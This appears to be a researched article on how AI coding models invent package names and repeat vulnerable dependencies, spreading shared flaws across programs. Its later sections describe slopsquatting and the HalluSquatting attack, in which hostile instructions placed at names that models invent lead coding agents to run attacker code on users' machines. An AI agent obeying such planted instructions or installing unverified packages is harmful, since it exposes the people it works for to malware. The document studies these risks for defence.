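# Shared security flaws in AI-generated code and the software supply chain

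## How one model's mistake can reach many programs

Software developers now get much of their code from language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write new text, including programs. A few companies make the models that most developers use. If one of these models tends to write code with a particular security flaw, the same flaw can appear in a clinic's booking system and an unrelated shop's website. Correlated vulnerabilities are security flaws that occur together across separate programs more often than independent mistakes would. They existed before AI, because programmers have long built on shared components and copied from the same tutorials, but more decisions about code now pass through the same few models.

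### Packages, registries and installation

Nearly all software reuses existing code. A programmer who needs to read a spreadsheet or draw a chart usually uses a package, which is a bundle of code that someone else published for reuse. A package that a program needs to run is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, so a project that lists ten packages may bring in hundreds.

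Most of this code sits in package registries, which are public stores such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can publish. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) describe the uploads as anonymous and without rigorous oversight. They note that attackers have for years published malware under names similar to legitimate packages' names.

A programmer installs a package by typing one command with the package's name. If the name exists in the registry, the installer downloads the package and everything it depends on, then puts the files where the program can find them. The installer doesn't check whether the name is the one the programmer needed or whether the publisher is honest.

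Until July 2026, npm's installer by default also ran any installation scripts that a package or its transitive dependencies carried, on the user's machine. GitHub, the code-hosting company that runs npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). GitHub's *upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the new version would run such scripts only from packages that a project had explicitly allowed. By default, it would also stop fetching dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses outside the registry. The version came out on 8 July, according to Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026). It removes an attacker's easiest opportunity to run code on machines that have the update. A malicious package is still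 dangerous, because its ordinary code runs whenever a program that depends on it calls that code, with the program's access to files and passwords.

### What a coding agent decides

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a codebase, edit files, run commands and install packages. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples of agents that explore a repository, change it, and then build and test the result.

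Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a login page. The agent has to pick a package and get its name right, then decide how the program stores passwords, how it handles hostile form input, and which users may see which records. The request probably mentions none of this. A person writing the page by hand would face the same choices and might also make them badly, but that person's bad habits would affect only their own work, while a model's habits affect the code it writes for everyone who uses it.

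Human review could catch some of the bad choices. Sun and colleagues write, however, that developers review agents' changes at a decreasing rate, and the changes themselves tend to be broad. About 87% of the pull requests that agents start on GitHub touch several files, against 79% of those with no detected agent, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which takes effect when the change is accepted into it.)

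### How much code AI writes

Nobody has measured the share of all new code that comes from AI. The best-known figure comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that he put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 25% in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the figure covers only Google, where engineers approve the code.

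Surveys across many employers give lower figures. Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals about 2025. EconoTimes reports that, on average, they estimated that 42% of the code they contributed was AI-generated or "significantly assisted" by AI. DX's *ai generated merged code holds steady at 30* puts the share at about 30% of merged code in the first quarter of 2026, based on responses from developers at more than 500 organisations. Both figures are respondents' estimates of their own work. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an earlier analysis of the code itself, covering more than 30 million Python contributions. It found that about a third of new functions in the United States were written with AI support by the end of 2024.

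Counts of agents' activity are more recent and have risen fast. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Rojas, drawing on the company's annual report, gives the September volume as 110 million. The percentage is of proposed changes, not lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it includes only the agents GitHub can detect. Outsiders can detect fewer agents. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, found a public sign of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 recent public pull requests it sampled. *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) found a disclosed AI marker on only 4.13% of 308,354 commits (saved changes) to critical open-source packages.

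Such low figures partly reflect missing labels. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, combined several detection methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one snapshot. Looking up known bot accounts, the method most adoption studies rely on, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Maintainers of critical packages may also use agents less than other people, and counts of disclosed markers cannot separate the two explanations.

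### Three routes to a shared flaw

In the simplest case, called within-model recurrence, one model repeats the same mistake in many programs. For example, a thousand customers each ask it for an application, and it leaves out the same permission check in many of them. The programs share no files or dependencies, so an inventory of components would not connect them.

Different models can also produce the same flaw or invent the same package name (cross-model overlap). Companies train their models on much of the same public code, so some overlap would be unsurprising. Its extent matters because a customer who changes supplier, or uses several at once, gains little protection if the suppliers' models make the same mistakes. GitHub now sells such a mix in Copilot Fusion, which picks a model or a combination of models for each step of a coding task (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

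The remaining route is a shared component, where many programs install the same bad package. This route doesn't require AI, and most of the npm attacks of the past year used it. It is also the easiest to trace, since each program's dependency list names the package.

A hallucinated package is one that a model names even though no package by that name existed when the model wrote it. Spracklen and colleagues found that all 16 models they tested produced some. A name invented once for one user does little harm. But if the model gives the same name to many users, and an attacker has registered a malicious package under it (slopsquatting), the repeated error can put the same malicious component into many programs.

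### What correlation changes

If each of *n* programs has a particular flaw with probability *p*, the expected number of vulnerable programs is *np*. This number doesn't depend on *r*, the correlation between any two programs, which is 0 when knowing whether one has the flaw doesn't help predict whether the other does, and 1 when they always have it or lack it together.

The variance does depend on *r*. Each program contributes *p*(1−*p*) to it. Each program also forms a pair with *n*−1 others, and every such pairing adds a covariance of *rp*(1−*p*). Summing over all *n* programs gives

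$$\mathrm{Var} = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

Every row below assumes 1,000 programs, each with a 10% chance of having the flaw, so the mean number of vulnerable programs is always 100. The last column gives the number of independent programs whose vulnerable share would vary as much as it does in that row, which is *n* divided by the bracketed term in the formula.

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent programs |
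|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 |

If the programs are independent, the count stays between roughly 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. A correlation of 0.01 between programs, too small to notice by comparing two of them, more than triples the standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean, and averaging over a thousand programs reduces the variation only about as much as averaging over ten independent ones.

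The formula gives the standard deviation of the number of vulnerable programs, but not the shape of the distribution. In one hypothetical case, a new model has a 10 in 19 chance of a habit that puts the flaw into 19% of its programs, and otherwise never produces it. Out of 1,000 programs, either about 190 are vulnerable or none are. In another case, there is one chance in 91 that the model puts the flaw into every program it writes, and a 9% flaw rate otherwise. Usually about 90 programs are vulnerable and, very rarely, all 1,000 are. Both cases have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 95, with *r* equal to 0.1. An insurer would want to know which case it faced, but could not determine that from an estimate of *r* alone.

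Market concentration affects the standard deviation through the average of *r* over all pairs of programs. Suppose *r* is 0.1 between programs by the same model and 0 between programs by different ones. The average then depends on how often two programs picked at random share a model, and estimates of this differ. Amplifying attributes 83% of the visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code, so two random pieces would both come from Claude Code about 69% of the time (0.83 squared). That alone would put the standard deviation near 79. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly, but that Claude Code was the main tool of only 31%. It would be the main tool of both of two random developers about 10% of the time, which would put the standard deviation at 31 or more.

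The survey is probably the better guide because Amplifying counts different agents in different units and includes only labeled work, and Claude Code's commits often carry a label. Neither source counts models, and a tool may run several. If *r* were also 0.1 between different models, market shares would not affect the result, and the standard deviation would return to 95.

The correlation does not change the risk that a single program has the flaw, which stays at 10%. But once an attacker has found the flaw in one program, the chance that another program has it is *p* + *r*(1−*p*), which in the example is 19% instead of 10%. The relative increase is far larger for rare flaws. For a flaw that occurs in one program in a thousand, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance at the next target from 0.1% to about 10%, and the attacker can reuse the work from the first discovery with little extra effort.

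Shared flaws can also help defenders, who know where to look in other programs once they find a flaw in one. How many programs a single repair fixes depends on how the flaw reached them. The publisher of a faulty package can release a corrected version, and every program that updates will receive it. A company that finds an insecure pattern in its model's code can retrain the model or change the agent's standing instructions. This improves the code the agent writes from then on, but programs already written keep the flaw until somebody edits each of them. If several companies' models produce the same pattern, each company has to correct its own.

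## Package names that models invent: measurements from 2024 and 2026

Researchers have measured how often models invent package names and how often the same invented name recurs, either from the same model or from another company's model. Two large studies, from 2024 and 2026, used the same sets of prompts.

### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested three of OpenAI's GPT models and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Half of the prompts were programmers' questions from the site Stack Overflow. For the other half, a Llama model turned the descriptions of the 5,000 most popular packages in each registry into coding requests. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, which produced 576,000 code samples.

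The packages that a piece of code needs are hard to identify. A Python program loads other people's code with an import statement, which names a module, and the module's name can differ from the package's. For example, a program that uses the image-processing package pillow contains the line `import PIL`. Install commands name the package, but they appeared in only about 7% of the output. So the researchers also showed each sample to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code required. Then they gave the model the original task again and asked which packages would be useful. They compared the names with complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024 and counted any missing name as hallucinated.

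The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times. Of these mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) were hallucinated, with 205,474 distinct names among them. The hallucination rate averaged 5.2% for the GPT models and 21.7% for the open ones. Rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.7% for the smallest CodeLlama model in JavaScript.

To test whether models repeat the names they invent, the researchers picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. A large share of the invented names were therefore repeated consistently, and anyone who sent the same prompt to the same model would encounter them.

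The sample probably makes invented names seem to recur more consistently than they usually do, because a name that a model produces nearly every time is more likely to appear in the first run, and so enter the sample, than one it produces once in fifty runs. The test also repeated each prompt word for word, while real users phrase the same request differently. It covered four models, in Python only. The 2026 study ran each prompt once per model, so it provides no newer figure for how often names recur.

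### Five models in 2026

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) sent the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. He took package names from the install commands and import statements in the answers rather than asking the models to list packages.

In November 2026 he checked the candidate names against the live registries, using two separate lookup services for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if every check showed it was missing. A name counts as hallucinated if the package didn't exist when the model wrote the answer, even if somebody registered it afterwards, as happened to about 1% of them within six months.

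The table gives his hallucination rates in percent. A refusal is an answer in which the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | Per package mention | Per Python mention | Per JavaScript mention | Per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
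| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer, because it refused almost a third of the prompts and each refusal counts as an answer without an invented package. Leaving refusals out raises its rate per answer to 3.1%, above Haiku's and DeepSeek's.

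These rates are about the same as those of the GPT models in 2024. Open models have improved more. Those tested in 2024 averaged 21.7%, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is now in the middle of the group. That improvement may not extend to smaller models. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models small enough to run on modest hardware. With ordinary settings, between 16.1% and 47.9% of the packages these models recommended did not exist.

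Churilov's rates may understate how often models invent package names in everyday use, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have been trained on them. He did not test this with new prompts. The results for two models are also in doubt. He ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and DeepSeek's service returned a different model's identifier during the run, so the company may have switched models.

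None of the five could search the web or work as an agent, so the rates may be higher than those of coding agents. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can choose something else. But if somebody has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning.

### Why the earlier 2026 figures were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62–6.10% per mention and reported 127 names that all five models had invented. These figures have spread widely, but version 4, from November 2026, replaces them.

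The earlier versions had compared names with the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues released with their study. The new checks removed 1,592 of the 7,955 mentions that had counted as hallucinated, or a fifth. Of those, 906 were correct import statements, such as `import PIL`, in which the module's name differs from the package's. Another 305 were strings that the registries would not accept as names. In 299 cases, the package already existed when the model named it but was missing from the old lists. Churilov could not establish the status of most of the rest.

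The number of names shared by all five models fell for the same reasons. Churilov could not reproduce the figure of 127 from his stored data, which gave 139. Removing 26 names that had come only from correct import statements, five that belonged to packages that already existed, one extraction error and three names of uncertain status left 104.

Djire and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated Python rates through a similar error. Modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python and need no package, so a study that looks for them on PyPI may wrongly count them as invented. In Djire and colleagues' own tests, this mistake would have raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% with ordinary settings, and by up to 9.4 percentage points with one of the defences they tried. It is unclear how far this applies to the 2024 baseline. Churilov looked for such modules among the names that had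 failed the comparison with the 2024 study's lists and found none.

### Python, JavaScript and the wording of the request

In 2024, models invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python, but in 2026 all five models did so more often in Python. Python rates did not improve, at 3.59–5.76% per mention for the three GPT models of 2024 and 4.38–5.95% for the five models of 2026. In JavaScript, the range fell from 4.00–8.65% to 1.67–2.93%.

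Some of this fall could come from the change of method, since most of the 2024 names came from lists that the researchers had requested. However, the 2024 study also reports rates for install commands alone. For the GPT models, these were close to the overall rates in Python and higher in JavaScript, so the requested lists don't seem to have inflated the JavaScript figures. Some of the fall might still come from import statements, which Churilov counted but Spracklen and colleagues did not. If models mostly import well-known packages, counting imports would lower the rate.

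*Importing Phantoms*, by Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), tested 11 models on 13 coding tasks, each phrased in seven ways and repeated five times, and measured the share of answers with at least one hallucinated package. The average was lowest for JavaScript, at 14.7%, compared with 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust, which has a much smaller registry. Individual results ranged from 0.22%, or one answer in 455, to 46.15%. Several tasks involved obscure or very old products, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models invent packages in everyday requests.

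The study also took names from import statements and describes no correction for modules named differently from their packages. Uncorrected mismatches would raise its Python rate. Churilov did correct for them and still found a higher rate for Python, but his correction covers only about 1,157 common module names, so rarer mismatches still inflate that rate.

Djire and colleagues' results suggest that neither Python nor JavaScript consistently has the higher rate of invented package names. Tested with the same method, three of the eight models had a higher rate in Python, four had a higher rate in JavaScript, and one had the same rate in both. Every model had its highest rate in Ruby or Rust, and the highest overall was 63.1% of package mentions, for a small model in Rust.

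The wording of a prompt can affect how often models invent package names more than the programming language does. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, asked four older models each of 104,782 programming questions in four ways: unchanged, with a request for example code, with a request for one package that would solve the problem, and with a request for five. For Python questions, 8.36% of the packages GPT-4o-mini named were hallucinated when the question was unchanged, compared with 37.09% when the prompt asked for a package.

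In PHP, part of the problem was that models often left the vendor out of package names, which consist of a vendor and a product. One Llama model's hallucination rate reached 74.4% even on the plain questions.

The source of the prompts has a less consistent effect. All five of Churilov's models invented more names for the machine-written requests (about 5% of mentions) than for the Stack Overflow questions (2–3%). In 2024, nearly every model invented more for the Stack Overflow questions, possibly because models were asked for useful packages even when answering a question required none.

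Counts of distinct names depend on the prompts too. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, a testing technique that produced more varied coding tasks than earlier methods and triggered more distinct invented names. The 205,474 names from 2024 therefore reflect one particular set of prompts, and a different set would add more.

### The same name from different models

Churilov compared his five models in pairs to measure how often different models invent the same names. He used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names that both models invented divided by the number that at least one of them invented. For example, if one model invents six names, another invents five, and two names are on both lists, the pair has nine distinct names and a similarity of 2/9, or about 0.22.

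The average similarity over Churilov's ten pairs is 0.219, almost the same as in this example. For two lists of equal length, that means about 36% of each model's invented names are also on the other's list. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini have the highest similarity, at 0.342, with 344 names in common out of 1,005 distinct names across both lists. The two Anthropic models have one of the lowest, at 0.176, so having the same maker does not guarantee that two models invent similar names.

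All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 in Python and 16 in JavaScript. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but 2,699 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions, or 42%. When a developer encounters an invented name, it is therefore much more likely to be one of these 104 than if all the names were equally common. Another 128 names were each invented by exactly four of the models.

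Spracklen and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in 2024. In their Python tests, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, and they concluded that hallucinations are mostly model-specific. The two figures measure different things and can both be true of the same data, so the difference between them doesn't show that models have since grown more alike.

In a hypothetical example, five models each invent 100 names. All five invent the same 36, and each model's other 64 are unique to it. Any two models then share 36 of their 164 distinct names, a Jaccard similarity of 0.22. But the five lists together contain 356 distinct names, and 320 of them, or 90%, appear on only one list.

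The choice of models also affects the 2024 figure. Most of the 16 models were weak by present standards and invented package names far more often than the GPT models did. In Python, the smallest CodeLlama model accounted for 27,814 hallucinated mentions, ten times as many as GPT-4 Turbo. In a percentage of distinct names, a name that one weak model produced once counts as much as one that every model repeats. The 2024 names also did not go through Churilov's checks against live registries. Finding out whether overlap has really grown would require applying one measure to both collections, which neither paper does.

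Li and Gao report even less overlap in invented packages among their four models, an average of 0.62%. The overlap was higher within model families, at 6.02% for the two GPT models and 11.13% for the two Llama models. They give no formula for the rate, so it can't be compared directly with Churilov's 0.219. Their models were also older and invented names very often, so each would have a long list of names that no other model produced.

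### Possible causes

Spracklen and colleagues tested several explanations for the invented names. Deleted packages, which a model might remember from its training data, accounted for only 0.17% of the invented Python names. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so the models sometimes mixed up the languages. Misspellings explained little, since 13.4% of the names were within two characters of a real one and almost half were at least six characters away. High randomness settings produced many more invented names, but restricting the models to their most likely words did not reduce the rate, so random word choice alone did not explain them.

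Of the 104 invented names that all five of Churilov's models share, 54 are a single character away from a registered package, and these account for most of the shared mentions. Such near misses may be common because the registries now contain millions of names, but they also suggest that models share errors mainly when the invented name is close to a real one.

Churilov proposes two reasons why different companies' models produce the same wrong name. They may have trained on the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. Or they may apply a naming convention too broadly. For example, the web framework Ember delivers its modules inside its main package but gives them names that begin with `@ember/`, as if each were a separate npm package, so a model could easily try to install one separately. Both explanations are plausible, but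 neither has been tested. Testing them would require access to the training data or experiments on models trained with different data.

The explanations for the difference between languages are also untested, and npm's size has been used to explain both higher and lower rates for JavaScript. Churilov reports that Spracklen and colleagues attributed JavaScript's higher rate in 2024 to npm's large and fragmented collection of names. Krishna and colleagues suggest that npm's size could explain why JavaScript's rate was lower in their tests, because an invented name is more likely to exist already. Churilov suspects that newer models have learned npm's naming style better than Python's more varied one.

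Larger models generally invent fewer package names. Krishna and colleagues found that a model's hallucination rate per answer had a correlation of −0.54 with its size and −0.79 with its score on a common coding test. But there are clear exceptions. In their Python tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 invented packages in 5.5% of answers and the 70-billion-parameter version in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better than the larger Sonnet 4.6. Churilov at first attributed this partly to a reasoning mode he thought Haiku had used, but withdrew that explanation after finding that his code had never switched the mode on.

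### Other risky components, and old versions of real packages

Models also invent outside components other than packages. Li and Gao found that, depending on the model, 1.7–3.4% of the web domains and 5.8–18.0% of the GitHub accounts referenced in the generated code did not exist. The worst results came from a further 20,010 prompts asking for configuration files for GitHub's service that automatically builds and tests software. Such files can call on plugins that other people publish, and 70–96% of the plugins that the models named could not be located. In addition, 2.6–4.7% of the packages did exist but carried a notice that their owners no longer maintained them.

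A model can also choose a real package but pick an old version with known flaws. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that stops coding agents from adding outdated dependencies. The paper cites research that found security problems to be four times as likely in systems with outdated dependencies as in up-to-date ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten recent models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each package they imported. The researchers then looked up each version in a database of CVEs, which are numbered public records of individual vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, 36.7–55.7% of the tasks involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities (72–91%, depending on the model) had been public before the model's training data ended. The typical version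 was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended, perhaps because older releases appear in more tutorials and project files.

These percentages overstate how often the models chose a vulnerable version, because the researchers included only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability and substituted the newest release as of February 2026 where a model gave no version number. When asked for a separate dependency file, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6.45% of packages, but 28.1% of its tasks still counted as vulnerable, mostly because of these substitutions.

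The substitution also distorts part of the evidence that models choose the same versions. Version 6.0.1 of the web framework Django tops the researchers' list of shared vulnerable choices, with 400 appearances across all ten models. Nine of those models had training data that ended before Django 6.0 came out, so they are very unlikely to have chosen it.

The version numbers that the models did write are better evidence of shared flaws. For requests, a package for fetching web pages that has more than 50 published versions, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability. For Django REST framework, 73% were 3.14.0, which also has one. Each of these versions appeared in the results of at least nine of the ten models. A company that switched from one of these models to another would therefore often get the same vulnerable release of requests, even though the two models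 would probably invent mostly different package names.

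## Invented package names that somebody registered

Researchers have shown that each step of slopsquatting can happen, from registering an invented name to getting a person or an agent to install the package, but they mostly used harmless packages of their own. There is much less evidence that criminals have carried out a complete attack.

### huggingface-cli

The first well-known case began with Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security. Willison (2024) recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented package names came up repeatedly. One was huggingface-cli. A tool with that name exists, but it comes as an optional part of a package with a different name. Nobody had registered huggingface-cli on PyPI, so Lanyado published a harmless package under that name.

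Willison gives 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. Both figures count downloads rather than people. Security scanners download new packages automatically, and a company's build server may download the same package every time it runs. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* also notes that it is unclear whether the people who installed the package got the name from generated code, bad advice on a forum or their own mistake. The real tool is called huggingface-cli, so a person could easily guess the wrong package name without AI.

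There is better evidence that the name reached real projects. According to a report by The Register in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba's installation instructions for a project called GraphTranslator included a step to install Lanyado's package. Anyone who followed the instructions would have run whatever code Lanyado had put there. The package did nothing harmful, and the project later removed the reference.

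### react-codeshift

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered react-codeshift on npm. The name seems to combine those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions to run react-codeshift when he registered it.

Eriksen traced all 237 repositories to one change that a developer made to a public project in October 2025. The change added 47 skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two included an instruction to run react-codeshift. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies of the project. One user had put the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese.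 None of the repositories was major.

The 237 repositories are therefore evidence of one invention that people copied, not of a model inventing the same name 237 times.

The new package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to registry mirrors and scanners, which usually stop downloading an unused package after a day. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is plausible, but download counts don't identify who downloaded the package, and a person following the same instructions would be counted the same way. The package was empty and harmed nobody.

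People make similar mistakes, so some of the names an attacker could claim have nothing to do with AI. Eriksen explains in *npx Confusion* that he began looking for unclaimed names in July 2025, after the official instructions for a database tool referred to an npm package that didn't exist.

### A leaked list of invented names

Churilov's 2026 study found package names that all five tested models invent. He reported the list privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket in April 2026, but the next day he published it by mistake in his project's public repository, where it stayed for more than six months. The names that only some of the models had invented remained private, so he could test whether publishing a list of invented names leads people to register them. He wrote down his analysis plan before checking the registries.

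| Names | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All published names | 1 of 104 | 1.0% |
| All unpublished names | 24 of 2,178 | 1.1% |
| Published names in the main comparison | 0 of 87 | 0.0% |
| Unpublished names in the main comparison | 2 of 101 | 2.0% |

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. The main comparison was between the published names and names that exactly four of the five models had invented, with both grouped by length and by how often the models produced them. It left out 17 published names that had no counterpart in their group, including the only published name that somebody had registered.

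Churilov found no detectable effect of publication, but the experiment could have missed a sizable one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, which would more than triple the normal rate if that rate is about 1%. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, there would still have been about a 17% chance (0.98^87) of seeing no registrations among 87 names. Churilov calculated that a study of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

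The leak also seems to have received little attention. Churilov knows of one public copy of the repository and 20 downloads of an archive that contained the list. Thirteen of the names had also appeared in earlier versions of his paper, where more people could have seen them. Somebody registered one of those 13 and none of the 91 that were only in the leaked list. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the registered package is empty. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a list circulated among people looking for names to attack.

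The experiment also cannot show that people register names because models invent them, since it has no comparison group of equally plausible names that models do not invent. Some of the 25 registrations may come from developers who happened to choose the same natural-sounding name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the 24 packages registered under unpublished names. Of the other two, one was an empty placeholder, and the other, which npm removed, carried malware.

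At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had already removed the malware when the models suggested the names, and npm had replaced its 13 packages with harmless placeholders. Attackers may have chosen some of the names because earlier models invented them, but the registry records don't distinguish this from the ordinary practice of imitating real packages' names.

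### HalluSquatting

A chatbot that invents a package name relies on somebody to act on it, but an agent can fetch the thing it has named. In July 2026, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, demonstrated an attack on such agents that they call HalluSquatting. The attacker registers the address of a code repository or a skill that models are likely to invent, and places hostile instructions there for the agent to read. An agent that follows them can run the attacker's code on the user's computer. (Unit 42, a security research group, describes a similar attack with invented web domains and calls it phantom squatting.)

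A GitHub address consists of an owner's name and a project's name. Users often remember only the project's name, so a model that doesn't look up the owner has to generate one. Spira and colleagues asked six models, 100 times each, for the command to copy each of 15 popular projects. The models gave a wrong address in 0.9% of answers for the five projects from 2013–2018 and in 92.4% for the ten created in 2025. Spira and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which for most of the models ended before the newer projects appeared. Later models may get these ten addresses right, but will have the same difficulty with projects that become popular after their training.

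Many of the wrong addresses are of no use to an attacker, because the supposed owner is an existing account or an obvious placeholder. About 27% of the answers for recent projects named an owner that nobody had registered, and models from several companies shared some of these answers. For another project, which lets people use Apple's earphones with other companies' devices, five of six models gave the same wrong owner most often. Four of them gave it 76–87% of the time.

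Spira and colleagues registered that owner's name and published a harmless copy of the project under it. They then asked six coding assistants, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, to fetch the project, with 20 attempts for each set-up. They added hostile instructions only on their own test machines. The complete attack worked in 20–65% of attempts, depending on the assistant, its model and what the instructions told it to do.

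The rates were higher for skills. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on a user's computer, can install skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. When Spira and colleagues asked it to install 14 skills by their displayed names, in 127 of 140 attempts it tried an identifier that nobody had registered. They had picked skills whose names were likely to cause such errors, so the figure does not apply to skills in general. But one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill in the marketplace. OpenClaw failed to find the right identifier for that skill in all 40 attempts across four models, and in 38 of them it tried the same unregistered identifier.

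Spira and colleagues trace this shared error to the instructions that the assistant receives about installing skills. Models from different companies can therefore make the same error because the software around them is the same, and they need not have learned it in training.

The software can also prevent the error by searching the web first. In tests with Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the agent searched, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. In January 2026, this agent gave a wrong address for the earphone project in 65–75% of runs with one of Google's models. A version from April searched far more often when the user asked for the project, and its error rate fell to 5.6%. When the user asked it to print the command instead, it seldom searched and was still wrong 90% of the time.

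Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted did not accept that the findings showed a security flaw in their own products. GitHub replied that the risk came from models and agents, and that letting people create repositories under unused names was expected behaviour. Anthropic closed the report because it concerned invented names in other companies' applications. OpenClaw's maintainers ruled the case out of scope because a trusted user had installed the skill. Cursor and OpenAI also said their bug bounty programmes did not cover the problem, while xAI referred the researchers to its safety team. The developers of NanoClaw, a smaller assistant, answered that its design already confined any damage to an isolated environment.

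Three respondents left open the possibility of changes. Google filed a bug with the product team, and Cline, which makes a coding assistant, said it would consider warnings. ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers were a supply-chain risk and said it was considering whether to reserve the riskiest names. It also objected that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because its automated checks look for malicious skills. The researchers put no malicious content on ClawHub or GitHub, so their experiment didn't test either site's checks and can't settle that objection. They cite other research in which simple techniques got past such scanners, and 824 malicious skills that another team found on ClawHub.

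### Unclaimed names in documentation written for agents

Some websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI systems and may include installation instructions. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reported in August that researchers at an Israeli start-up had collected 8,265 such files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and other big firms. They found at least one unregistered package or domain name in 120 files, each on a different site, which is about 2% of the domains.

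The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that, when run, only contacted their server and recorded which program had started the installation. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour. A few dozen other responses followed, from start-ups and more Fortune 500 companies. The programs that started the installations included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. None of the three companies responded to Ars Technica before it published the story.

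This is stronger evidence than a download count because it shows that the code ran inside companies and that agents started some of the installations. The agents took the names from the companies' own documentation, so it isn't evidence that models invented them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons the names were unclaimed, including renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and documentation written by a model. The reports don't include a count for each reason.

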